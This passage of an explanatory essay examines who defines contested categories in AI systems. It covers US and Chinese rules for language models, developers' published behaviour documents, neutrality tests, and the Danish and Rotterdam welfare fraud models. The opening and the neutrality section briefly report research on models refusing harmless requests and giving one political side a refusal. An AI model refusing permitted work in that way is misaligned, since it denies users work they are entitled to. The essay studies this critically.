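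Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models questionnaires and 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and medicine, and recorded how often the responses were safe. They then changed the instructions and looked for survey answers that changed along with behaviour. Agreement with the view that moral standards are relative tracked behaviour most closely. Models that shifted towards this view also gave more safe responses, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). But the shift was also correlated with refusing harmless requests, at 0.53, so both correlations may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

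Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a simple link between how models rate the world and how they behave. One prompt, based on contemplative ideas such as mindfulness and care, made the models rate the world as safer. A second prompt told them they were a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, and made them rate it as less safe. Both prompts sharply increased the share of safe responses. If these ratings had driven the behaviour, the two prompts should have had opposite effects. The tax evasion prompt seems to have worked mainly by making the models refuse more requests of all kinds.

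The objection therefore largely holds against using surveys to forecast particular decisions, but surveys are still useful for choosing what to examine. If models lean towards secular and individualist answers, an office that uses a model in cases involving religious charities or three-generation homes has a reason to check those cases first.

The city can test which meaning of "household" the model uses by running old applications through it. The city's 200 old applications include 16 homes for which the two definitions give different results. Staff could first run those 16 with the word undefined. If the answers match the shared-meals rule in 14 cases, staff have found the model's default meaning for this grant, which they could not have learned from a questionnaire. They could then add the city's parents-and-children definition and run the same homes again. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses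 this design to test models that moderate images, keeping the picture the same while changing the policy so that the correct answer changes. If the model follows the city's definition, its answers for those 14 homes should change too.

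## Governments and developers that write categories into general-purpose models

The city can test how its model interprets "household," but that interpretation comes from the developer's training. Some developers publish the rules they train by, and governments have begun to set such rules too. The United States restricts which models its agencies may buy, and China decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public.

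### What the American order defines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, six months after his orders against DEI spending. Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also means that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

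The order has a section of definitions, which covers "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". Trump left "neutral", "partisan" and "ideological dogma" undefined, and "woke" appears only in the title. DEI gets something close to a definition in the statement of purpose, where Trump listed what it includes in AI:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how outputs represent race or sex
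- incorporating concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism"
- discriminating by race or sex

Almost anyone would call distorting facts a fault, but incorporating a concept is harder to judge, because it could mean asserting that systemic racism exists or only being able to explain what people mean by it. A model that could do neither would be useless to an official summarising a civil rights complaint. The order largely leaves the people who carry it out to decide what freedom from such "dogmas" means in practice, a question raised in a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute.

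The examples in Trump's order are more persuasive than its definitions. One image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Trump blamed this on training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. Opponents of the order can accept that it was wrong to give someone who asked for a picture of the Founding Fathers a developer's idea of who ought to be in it, without telling them.

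The word "intentionally" and the exception for visible judgments narrow the rule a good deal. A developer has not intentionally encoded a default meaning that nobody chose, as may be true of the secular leanings that surveys have found in models. A developer can also comply by making its judgments visible, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

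The exception matters even more for decisions about people. When Justin Fox asked ChatGPT whether grants related "at all" to DEI, he was the end user requesting the judgment, so a model that fully complied with the order could have produced the same list. Trump also included a standard provision that the order gives no one a right enforceable against the government, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

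### From the order to the contract

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. Its neutrality principle omits the order's words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, descriptions of content filters and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

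Since the bias tests are optional and the vendor runs them, an agency could meet the minimum requirements just by collecting documents. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The alternative is for officials to test political neutrality themselves, which gives the government of the day more influence over the result.

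The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, restored the reference to DEI in its first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It also dropped the exception for judgments that the user requests or can see. The draft gave GSA the right to test models with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose.

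In the summer, a group of companies that included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the unbiased AI principles, among other things, in response to a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Vendors also face a practical difficulty because they often resell or build on a model that another company trained. The Office of Management and Budget acknowledges in its memo that what such a vendor can disclose or change depends on whether that company cooperates.

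The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments", Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. A contractor that loses a contract for breaking its terms may have to pay up to 25% of the value of the affected order towards the cost of removing the model.

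The neutrality principle is still in the order and the memo, so agencies still have to address it in their contracts. But for a company deciding how to train a model, the government's tests may now matter more than either document. If GSA keeps its benchmarks private, as its first draft allowed, the people who write the test questions will decide what counts as ideological, and the company won't learn their criteria until its model fails.

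### China's 31 risks

American agencies can ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to comply with a foreign government's rules, and a Chinese developer would have many to report. In July 2023, several Chinese ministries issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect that August. The measures require providers to "adhere to core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, endangers national security or damages the national image, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

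*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how to test for this. An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. Many of these risks would be familiar to regulators anywhere, but listing others, such as "harming the national image", protects the state from criticism.

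The main requirements are numerical.

| What the developer checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| General test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% refused |
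| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with no more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a developer from complying by making the model refuse to discuss politics. The questions the model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. If an assessor draws the minimum sample of 300 questions, the model can refuse no more than 15. It therefore has to discuss the Chinese system without producing anything on the list of risks.

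The overall pass mark allows a model to fail every question in a category. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on gender discrimination, so a model that gave a discriminatory answer to all 50 and acceptable answers to the rest would still score 97.5%.

Like Trump, the Chinese agencies defined technical terms and left the contested ones undefined. The standard defines seven terms, including "training data" and "classification model", but not "national image" or "social stability". Each developer has to write its own criteria for recognising the 31 risks. In practice, engineers at a company such as Baidu therefore decide what counts as a risk, knowing that officials will check their decisions.

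In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise explains how the checking works, based on a 2024 draft. Developers run the tests themselves and file their question banks and keyword lists with the authorities, who then run their own tests before granting a licence. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but provincial regulators often ask for more than it requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

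Enforcement continues after a model's release. In September 2026 the internet regulator reported that the makers of chatbots including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and outputs, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign mainly targeted false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent content, and harm to children.

### The developers' own rules

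Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic released the current constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026 and uses it in training. The philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself, as a professional who serves the public would. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people will not like it. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

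OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Since the February 2025 version, OpenAI has asked its models to pursue no agenda of their own, take an objective point of view and describe significant positions fairly. It does not require them to be neutral on topics such as slavery or genocide.

Both companies therefore rely on the category of questions on which reasonable people disagree, but neither fully defines it. Their examples help with the clearest cases, but the model has to classify the rest itself, based on what it learned in training.

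| | Who chose the categories | What outsiders can read | Who tests compliance | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, memo and clause | The president, the budget office and GSA | The rules, but possibly not the government's benchmarks | Vendors and agencies | Agency staff can report outputs; the public could comment on drafts of the clause |
| Chinese measures and standard | Ministries, with 41 companies, universities and state bodies drafting the standard | The rules, but the question banks go to the authorities | Developers, then the regulator | Users can complain to the provider |
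| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic's staff | The whole text | Mainly Anthropic | Invited experts comment; staff decide |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's staff | The whole text | Mainly OpenAI | Anyone can send comments; staff decide |

The last column lists little that a decision subject can use. If an agency uses a model to sort grant applications, the official is the user, and the applicant may never see an output to report. Applicants could write to OpenAI about the Model Spec, but OpenAI would not have to act on their comments and could not award them the grant anyway. In the terms used earlier, they may have a chance to be consulted but have no standing.

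### One question under four sets of rules

Suppose a user asks, "Is a transgender woman a woman?" Some people answer yes because they understand "woman" as a matter of gender identity or social role. Others answer no because they understand it as a matter of sex.

Trump named "transgenderism" among the concepts whose incorporation counts as DEI, so a vendor would run some risk if its model simply answered yes. He named no opposite concept, though a simple no would also encode a judgment on a disputed question. The safest compliant answer would describe the disagreement. An agency could still put its own definition in the prompt, since the order permits judgments that the user asks for. It would already have a definition, because Trump had told agencies in Order 14168 to use "woman" to mean an adult human female.

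In China, a general-purpose model must be able to discuss gender, among other subjects, and gender discrimination is one of the 31 risks. Neither requirement mentions transgender people. Developers must also make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which suggests following majority opinion. But a developer would have to decide whose opinion to count, and the majority view could be discriminatory.

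Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should set out the main positions without volunteering its own. A model following OpenAI's Model Spec should do much the same. Their answers might differ in tone, but a reader would probably struggle to tell which company's rules produced each one.

Choosing the words is harder. One writer will describe the person as "assigned male at birth", another as "biologically male", and each may think the other's phrase is loaded. Many transgender people reject "transgenderism", the word in Trump's order. A rule to use neutral terms works only if someone has decided which terms are neutral, and that choice is a large part of the dispute on this subject.

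If a college asks a model to check eligibility for a women's scholarship and allows only "yes" or "no", the model can't describe both positions. Either answer for a transgender applicant will follow one of them, so the college has to supply a definition of "woman" or accept the model's.

### Asking the public

If developers have to choose, they could ask other people what to choose. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this with about 1,000 Americans in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

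About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's on a test covering nine social characteristics, including age, race and disability. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, and showed similar political leanings on a survey-based test.

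The two models differed mainly in their constitutions, so comparing them gives better evidence that written principles affect behaviour than comparing different companies' products would. The participants fell into two broad groups, and statements that divided them were left out of the constitution. For example, some people wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights and others wanted it to put individual liberty first, but neither statement was included. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it leaves the most disputed questions to the model's defaults.

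OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, started from an existing document, the company's Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to value-laden prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those the Model Spec implied, used the disagreements to draft changes, and adopted some while postponing or rejecting others. Because the project directly produced a revised document rather than two models to compare, it provides less evidence about model behaviour than Anthropic's experiment does.

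Participants in both projects influenced the text, but the companies chose the participants and the questions, and decided what to do with the answers. Neither project gave the public a binding vote. A developer might reply that 1,000 volunteers have no mandate to bind anyone, and that it remains responsible for what its model does. That's a fair point, but nobody gave the company a mandate either.

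### Whether neutrality can be specified

People who think neutrality can be specified usually point to symmetry. A tester can ask a model for an essay in favour of more immigration and another in favour of less. If the model writes a careful page for the first and answers the second with a refusal or a paragraph full of warnings, it has treated the two sides differently, and the tester can see this without knowing the right level of immigration. Judges and civil servants also have political opinions, but societies still expect them to treat people alike and can often tell when they don't.

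Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A language model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the main judge, but Claude didn't score highest, and Anthropic released the materials for others to use. OpenAI's test the month before instead used about 500 prompts ranging from neutral to politically charged, and found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors.

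Critics reply that someone must decide which questions deserve symmetrical treatment. Few people would want a model to write equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, as if both views were reasonable. So a tester needs a list of settled questions, and people often disagree about what belongs on it. Trump treats systemic racism as part of an ideology, while many social scientists treat it as a finding. The Chinese government treats the socialist system as settled, and a liberal democrat would not. Neutrality between America's two main parties also offers little to someone who disagrees with both.

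Jillian Fisher and colleagues accept much of this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), but argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, for example by presenting several views or disclosing a model's leaning. This seems the most sensible position, because being unable to specify perfect neutrality doesn't justify building a model that writes campaign speeches for only one party.

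There is good evidence that instructions can reduce the slant readers perceive in a model's answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) collected 180,126 comparisons of answers from 24 models, made by about 10,000 Americans. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence, readers found them less slanted, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models. The study measured slant as readers perceived it, so they could have rated a balanced answer as slanted because it annoyed them, or a misleading one as neutral because it pleased them.

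Government rules can have large effects too. Euronews (2024) reported that China's most popular chatbots declined questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests because of government regulations. According to the technology site The Decoder, a laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai gave the chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%. The two models differed in many other ways, so the rules may not account for the whole gap. The test also used "safe" in a different sense from OpenAI's, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-4o was unsafe in OpenAI's sense.

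These tests mostly measure how a model answers questions, and are less useful for predicting how it will label a case. A paired test could be adapted to check labelling. Before using ChatGPT on the humanities grants, Fox could have given it two invented descriptions, one of a project promoting DEI and one of a project criticising it. A "Yes" to both would have suggested that the model was sorting by subject, while a "Yes" to only the first would have suggested that it was sorting by viewpoint. Fox would still have had to decide which kind of sorting he wanted, and whether the law allowed it.

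## Who counts as single, foreign or suspicious: benefit fraud models in Denmark and the Netherlands

A public body that builds its own model does not have to accept a supplier's definitions. Denmark and the Dutch city of Rotterdam both built models to find people receiving benefits they were not entitled to, and both could start from their own benefit rules. Danish law, for example, gives some single people extra money. But a model cannot directly detect whether someone is single. It can only compare records, such as addresses, incomes and the number of rooms in a flat, and someone has to decide which ones look suspicious.

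Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, pays pensions, child benefits, parental leave and other support to about 2.4 million people. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines the agency's fraud checks, drawing on two years of interviews and information requests. Amnesty is a party to the dispute because it wants Denmark to pause the fraud models, but it publishes enough of the agency's own documents and figures for readers to judge many of its claims.

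### How a case reaches an investigator

Danish officials check whether an applicant qualifies for benefits, follow up some cases while payments continue, and open an in-depth investigation when they have doubts about a case. They use the fraud models only at this last stage, on people whose claims they have already approved.

The agency's Joint Data Unit links public registers of addresses, families, buildings, income and tax. Its models use this data to produce *undringslisten*, or "wonderlist", a list of people whose circumstances seem questionable. A control team takes cases from the list and drops them, investigates them or passes them to a municipality. One official estimated that the team handles 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, about 1,800 of them from the models. The rest come from neighbours, the police, social services and other authorities.

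Responsibility for the models' categories is hard to assign. The agency has no employees. ATP, a pension company, supplies its staff and computer systems and designs the models, some of them with the technology company NNIT. Single people get more money under a rule set by Parliament, but ATP's data scientists decided what a single person's records ought to look like. Officials told Amnesty that the agency's board could do little about the data and ethics guidelines ATP writes, and the Ministry of Employment said it had no power to instruct the agency.

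### From "single" to "unusual"

Single parents and single pensioners in Denmark can receive supplements that they lose if they start living with a partner. According to the caseworkers' guidelines, people cohabit when they share a household with someone they could marry and get the same practical and financial advantages as a married couple, with two people paying the bills and doing the housework. But under the same guidelines, "there are no fixed boundaries for when a person is single or cohabiting", and people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship.

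A former head of the Citizens Service described how difficult it can be to decide whether two people share a household. A divorced couple lived in the same building, he on the fourth floor and she on the ground floor. Their three children moved freely between the two homes, and the family ate together twice a week and shared an old car. Some of the former head's staff might have called that a common household, but he thought the couple led separate lives and had a good arrangement for the children. He warned against imposing "our own sense of what a family is".

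A caseworker can ask about the car and the dinners, but the "Really Single" model uses only register data. Its known inputs include income, marital status, past partners, how long someone has lived in the area, and a "housing score" based on the home's size and number of rooms. It uses an isolation forest, a method for finding people whose records are unlike everyone else's.

The method picks an input and a cut-off at random, such as "more than 120 square metres", and splits the recipients into two groups. It keeps splitting each group until every person is alone, then repeats the process many times. People with unusual records tend to take fewer splits to isolate than people with ordinary ones. In the standard version, the score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the person and c is the average expected for the sample size. For a sample of 256 people,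 c is about 10.2, so someone isolated after an average of 5 splits scores 0.71 and someone isolated after an average of 12 scores 0.44. The agency redacted many details, so its version may differ.

Amnesty calls the model "unsupervised" in one place and "supervised" in another, but an isolation forest does not normally need examples of fraud. If the agency's version works in the usual way, the score measures how rare someone's circumstances are, not how likely they are to have a hidden partner. The agency would then be using rarity as a proxy for a false claim to be single.

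Some of the inputs are more closely related to the question. According to the agency's documentation, the income input helps find people who earn so little that they probably could not manage alone. Such a low income is a sensible clue that someone else is paying the rent, but it also describes people who are very poor. The measures of housing and "atypical" residence appear to be among the most influential inputs in the agency's chart of how strongly each one affects the result.

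### A husband with two addresses and a widow with five relatives

A man whom Amnesty calls Charles had been married for almost 46 years, and his wife lived in a nursing home because of a disability. His municipality wrote to ask whether they were still married and told him they should be separated because they now had two addresses. He had to sign a letter confirming they did not intend to separate or divorce.

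Amnesty does not claim that a model selected Charles. But someone in a similar position who received a single pensioner's supplement could easily be an outlier in "Really Single". The registers would show a marriage, two addresses and one person in a home big enough for two. Each of these facts is common, but few people combine all three, so a few splits might be enough to isolate the record. The couple have an innocent reason for living apart, which is the wife's disability. In a statement to the employment minister two weeks after Amnesty published its study, Udbetaling Danmark (2024) stressed that the Joint Data Unit may not use sensitive personal data, including health data. This rule protects the couple's privacy, but it probably also prevents the model from taking the disability into account.

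A second address was a reason to doubt Charles's marriage, but living apart does not always help people who say they are single. An official at Dane Age, an organisation for older people, told Amnesty about pensioners who were investigated for cohabiting because they spent a lot of time with someone who lived at a different address.

A three-generation home raises a different problem. Suppose a widow on a pension lives with her son, his wife and their three children. She cannot marry her son, and her daughter-in-law is already married, so she is not a cohabitant under the main part of the guidelines' definition. But six people in one flat may be unusual enough to raise her score. Agency officials said that an address with "far too many residents" for its size would count as an indicator of fraud, and gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. Most people would find that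 suspicious, but it is harder to decide where between six and 20 residents suspicion should start.

A model that looks for rare types of household will tend to select people from communities where those households are common. Amnesty cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14% of older Arabs, 22% of older people from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. If a model selected one in ten older people who live this way, and nobody else, it would select 3 of every 1,000 older people from the majority and 41 of every 1,000 with a Pakistani background, even if it had no information about ethnicity. Amnesty could not establish that "Really Single" has this effect, because the agency did not provide the data to test it.

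If investigators contact the widow, she can dispute how the category "single" was applied to her by telling them that she is single, and she can probably prove it. But they would be investigating her because her household was classified as "unusual", and she can't deny that it is unusual in Denmark. She would have to argue that being unusual is a poor reason to investigate someone, and the process gives her no obvious way to do so.

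### How foreign is a pensioner?

The "Model Abroad" is meant to find people who have left Denmark without telling the agency and may be unlawfully taking benefits with them. The agency is mainly concerned about countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Denmark's agreements with EEA countries make it relatively simple to deal with recipients who move there.

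The model grades each person's ties to other countries using inputs including records of entry and exit, citizenship, property, bank accounts, income and an "unknown spouse". The agency told Amnesty that the model also grades attachment to Denmark and gives this more weight. The agency selects people for follow-up only if they have weak or no attachment to Denmark and a medium or high attachment to another country. According to internal documents, the control team agreed to focus on people with medium or high ties outside the EEA, and to choose those whose living conditions raised the most questions.

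Two pensioners could each spend the winter in a flat they own abroad, one in Spain and the other in Turkey. The pensioner in Spain would fall outside the groups the team focuses on, while the one in Turkey might fall inside them. This difference has a legal basis, because the EEA arrangements apply only to Spain.

Using citizenship is harder to justify. The agency argues that citizenship has a low weight and can never produce more than a weak attachment by itself. But a low weight can still matter to someone near the boundary between two grades. Suppose the "medium" grade starts at 10 points, and a flat and a bank account in Turkey are together worth 9. If Turkish citizenship adds 2 points, a Turkish citizen with these ties gets a medium grade, and a Danish citizen with the same ties does not.

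An official defended the use of citizenship by saying that people with a foreign passport have more reason to move "home" when they retire. This is plausible, and the agency found that strong ties outside the EEA were correlated with known fraud or control cases. But those cases came from earlier investigations. If officials scrutinised foreigners more closely in those investigations, they would have found more cases among them. Amnesty suggests checking tax residence instead. That would be less intrusive, but someone who conceals a move from the benefits agency may well have concealed it from the tax authority too.

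The model also defines "medium" and "high" relative to other recipients, not by a fixed standard such as months spent abroad. A pensioner's grade could therefore rise because other people sold their flats, even if the pensioner's own circumstances had not changed.

### What the agency disclosed

In 2019, researchers reported that the agency had about 60 models, for fraud checks and other purposes. Amnesty received redacted documents on four of them, but not the code, most of the weights or any data on the age, origin or income of the people selected. It could therefore describe a risk of discrimination but not measure actual discrimination. The agency did provide some results for 2023.

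| Model | Cases sent to the control team | Cases the team opened | Cases in which a benefit stopped or fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Model Abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Fictitious Employment and a related check on parental leave | 491 | 207 | 72 |

Amnesty calculates that 54% of the "Really Single" investigations and almost 90% of the "Model Abroad" investigations led to no further action. The agency had warned against this calculation because investigators may close a case in a later year than they opened it. Amnesty's percentages should be roughly right if the number of new cases was steady in 2023, but they are too high if it was rising. Either way, a much larger share of the "Really Single" investigations seems to have led to further action.

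Asked whether the models treat groups equally, an official said the team wants them to find roughly the same share of the real cases in each group, a measure called the true positive rate. This rate can be equal even when the models flag far more innocent people in one group than in another. For example, a model might find 8 of the 10 wrongly paid people in each of two towns, but also flag 2 innocent people in the first town and 40 in the second. The agency told Amnesty that it did not hold the demographic data Amnesty had requested, so it is unclear how thoroughly the agency can check even the true positive rate.

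The agency's board rejected most of Amnesty's criticism. Udbetaling Danmark argues that it uses no data on ethnicity or religion, that citizenship is not sensitive data, and that its models do not predict future behaviour or amount to the "social scoring" that EU law forbids. Caseworkers make every decision to stop or reduce a benefit. The board also denies that the models are a "black box", saying that its staff can explain every calculation. It withheld details to avoid showing people how to evade the checks, but gave a parliamentary committee a fuller account in confidence in August 2023.

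The worry about evasion is reasonable, since people adapt to rules they know about, but secrecy also affects people who have not committed fraud. A template letter from Copenhagen tells recipients that they were selected through a "registry comparison" based on "certain criteria", but does not name the criteria or mention a model. A municipal official said that people often phone to ask what the letter means. Recipients can send in a lease or bank statements to prove where they live, and they can appeal against a decision, but they have no way to learn that the size of their flat counted against them.

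Municipalities may soon rely on AI for more than a list of cases. Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reports that new legislation is bringing AI into municipal casework in earnest, and that the deputy head of the Danish Association of Social Workers has warned about it. The agency's defence depends on caseworkers' judgment as a safeguard, so it matters how much AI influences that judgment.

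### What counts as fraud

"Really Single" apparently does not need examples of fraud, but other models do, and someone has to label those examples. The Danish "Fictitious Employment" model is used to find people who invent a job, or exaggerate its pay, to claim parental leave. It was trained on about 30 known cases, all from 2016. Its inputs include a pay rise shortly before the leave, a failure to return to work and a job in a family member's company.

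Thirty cases are too few for a precise estimate. If 10 of the 30 involved a family company, the true share among all such frauds could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The cases also include only detected frauds. A scheme that fooled every official in 2016 would not be among them, so the model could not learn to recognise it.

Fraud usually means deliberate deception, but the Danish system also looks for errors. The agency judges its models by the share of flagged cases that the control team considers worth investigating, not by how many turn out to be fraud. Even when a benefit is stopped or reduced, the person may have misunderstood a form rather than lied. The difference matters a great deal to that person, though it hardly matters for recovering money. A list of people at risk of "fraud or error" does not show which one officials suspect.

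From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. The training data consisted of people whom officials had previously investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". With only these two labels, someone has to classify an honest mistake as either fraud or not fraud.

The labels also depend on how thoroughly investigators looked. Some recipients in Rotterdam had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Suppose 10% of recipients in each of two neighbourhoods break the rules. If home visits uncover 80% of violations and document checks uncover 40%, the recorded fraud rate will be 8% in a neighbourhood that gets only home visits and 4% in one that gets only document checks. A model trained on these labels would predict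 twice as much fraud in the first neighbourhood, although the true rates are the same.

### Inside the Rotterdam model

Journalists know far more about Rotterdam's model than Amnesty learned about Denmark's. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, made more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included that data, without names or postcodes, in the code behind charts it sent. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

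According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the model ran 315 inputs about each person through 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and was built to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. The model added up the results and converted them into a score between 0 and 1. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers.

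The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and language skills. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* also lists mental health history and hobbies. Many inputs were caseworkers' judgments, including comments on a person's physical appearance. Such comments are much harder for a recipient to correct than a wrong address, which they can fix by producing a lease. The model converts both to numbers, and no one can tell from the final score which inputs were opinions.

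Braun and colleagues tested how much a single characteristic changed a person's score by making two copies of the training data. They listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, kept all other inputs the same, and compared each person's two scores. This is better evidence of the effect of gender than comparing the actual men and women, who may also differ in age or income. They repeated the test for the other inputs.

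The model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents, people with roommates, people short of money, people with addiction problems and people who spoke poor Dutch. The effect of a trait varied from person to person, because a decision tree that splits on gender may then split on age or children. The journalists also combined traits. A mother struggling financially had one of the highest-risk profiles, and a man's score rose as they made him a migrant and placed him in a crowded, ethnically mixed neighbourhood. Both scored higher still if they were young and spoke poor Dutch.

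Language is the most contentious of these inputs. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Even if people who read Dutch badly make more mistakes on Dutch forms, that is a reason to provide an interpreter. It also shows again why a label that treats mistakes as fraud causes trouble.

The tests show that the model scored a woman as more suspicious than an otherwise identical man, but not how accurate it was for either. The journalists did not have investigation results for each group, so they could not tell whether people with higher scores broke the rules more often. They also had only the training data, which did not represent all of the city's recipients, though a synthetic version of the data let them check some of their results.

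The model's overall accuracy was poor. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find fraud in 10 cases out of 100, checks on 100 people selected by such a model would find it in 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

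Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. External auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data risked producing biased results, according to the WIRED and Lighthouse investigation as republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city told the journalists that its own assessments had also found bias it could not remove. The code contained a script for testing whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed it had not used the script.

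Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the Dutch model's biases could have been found beforehand if someone had examined its categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare. This is convincing for inputs such as language or appearance, which look questionable on a plain list, but less so for combinations of inputs. A person reading 315 inputs could hardly have predicted how the model's 500 decision trees would score a young mother with roommates, so a city needs to run tests as well.

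### Trying to make suspicion fair

Amsterdam spent years trying to avoid bias in its model, Smart Check (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). Rotterdam, by contrast, did not run its own bias test, and France's social security agency told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias.

Any city that attempts this has to decide what "unbiased" means. *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a statement from Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), lists four ways bias can arise: a model can use data about groups, or it can differ between groups in how it rates them, how accurate it is, or what kinds of error it makes. The council warns that all four cannot always be removed at once, because correcting one can make another worse.

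Suppose a city pays benefits to two groups of 1,000 people each, and wrongly pays 100 people in the first and 50 in the second. A perfect model would flag those 150 people, which is 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. If the city insists on equal selection, it can flag 75 people in each group, but then it misses 25 wrongly paid people in the first and investigates 25 people in the second who have done nothing wrong. Each version is fair by one measure and unfair by another, and the city has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy.

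No real model is perfect, and the true rates are seldom known. But a city that adjusts its model until the scores look equal still makes this choice, and benefit recipients have good reason to want a say in it.

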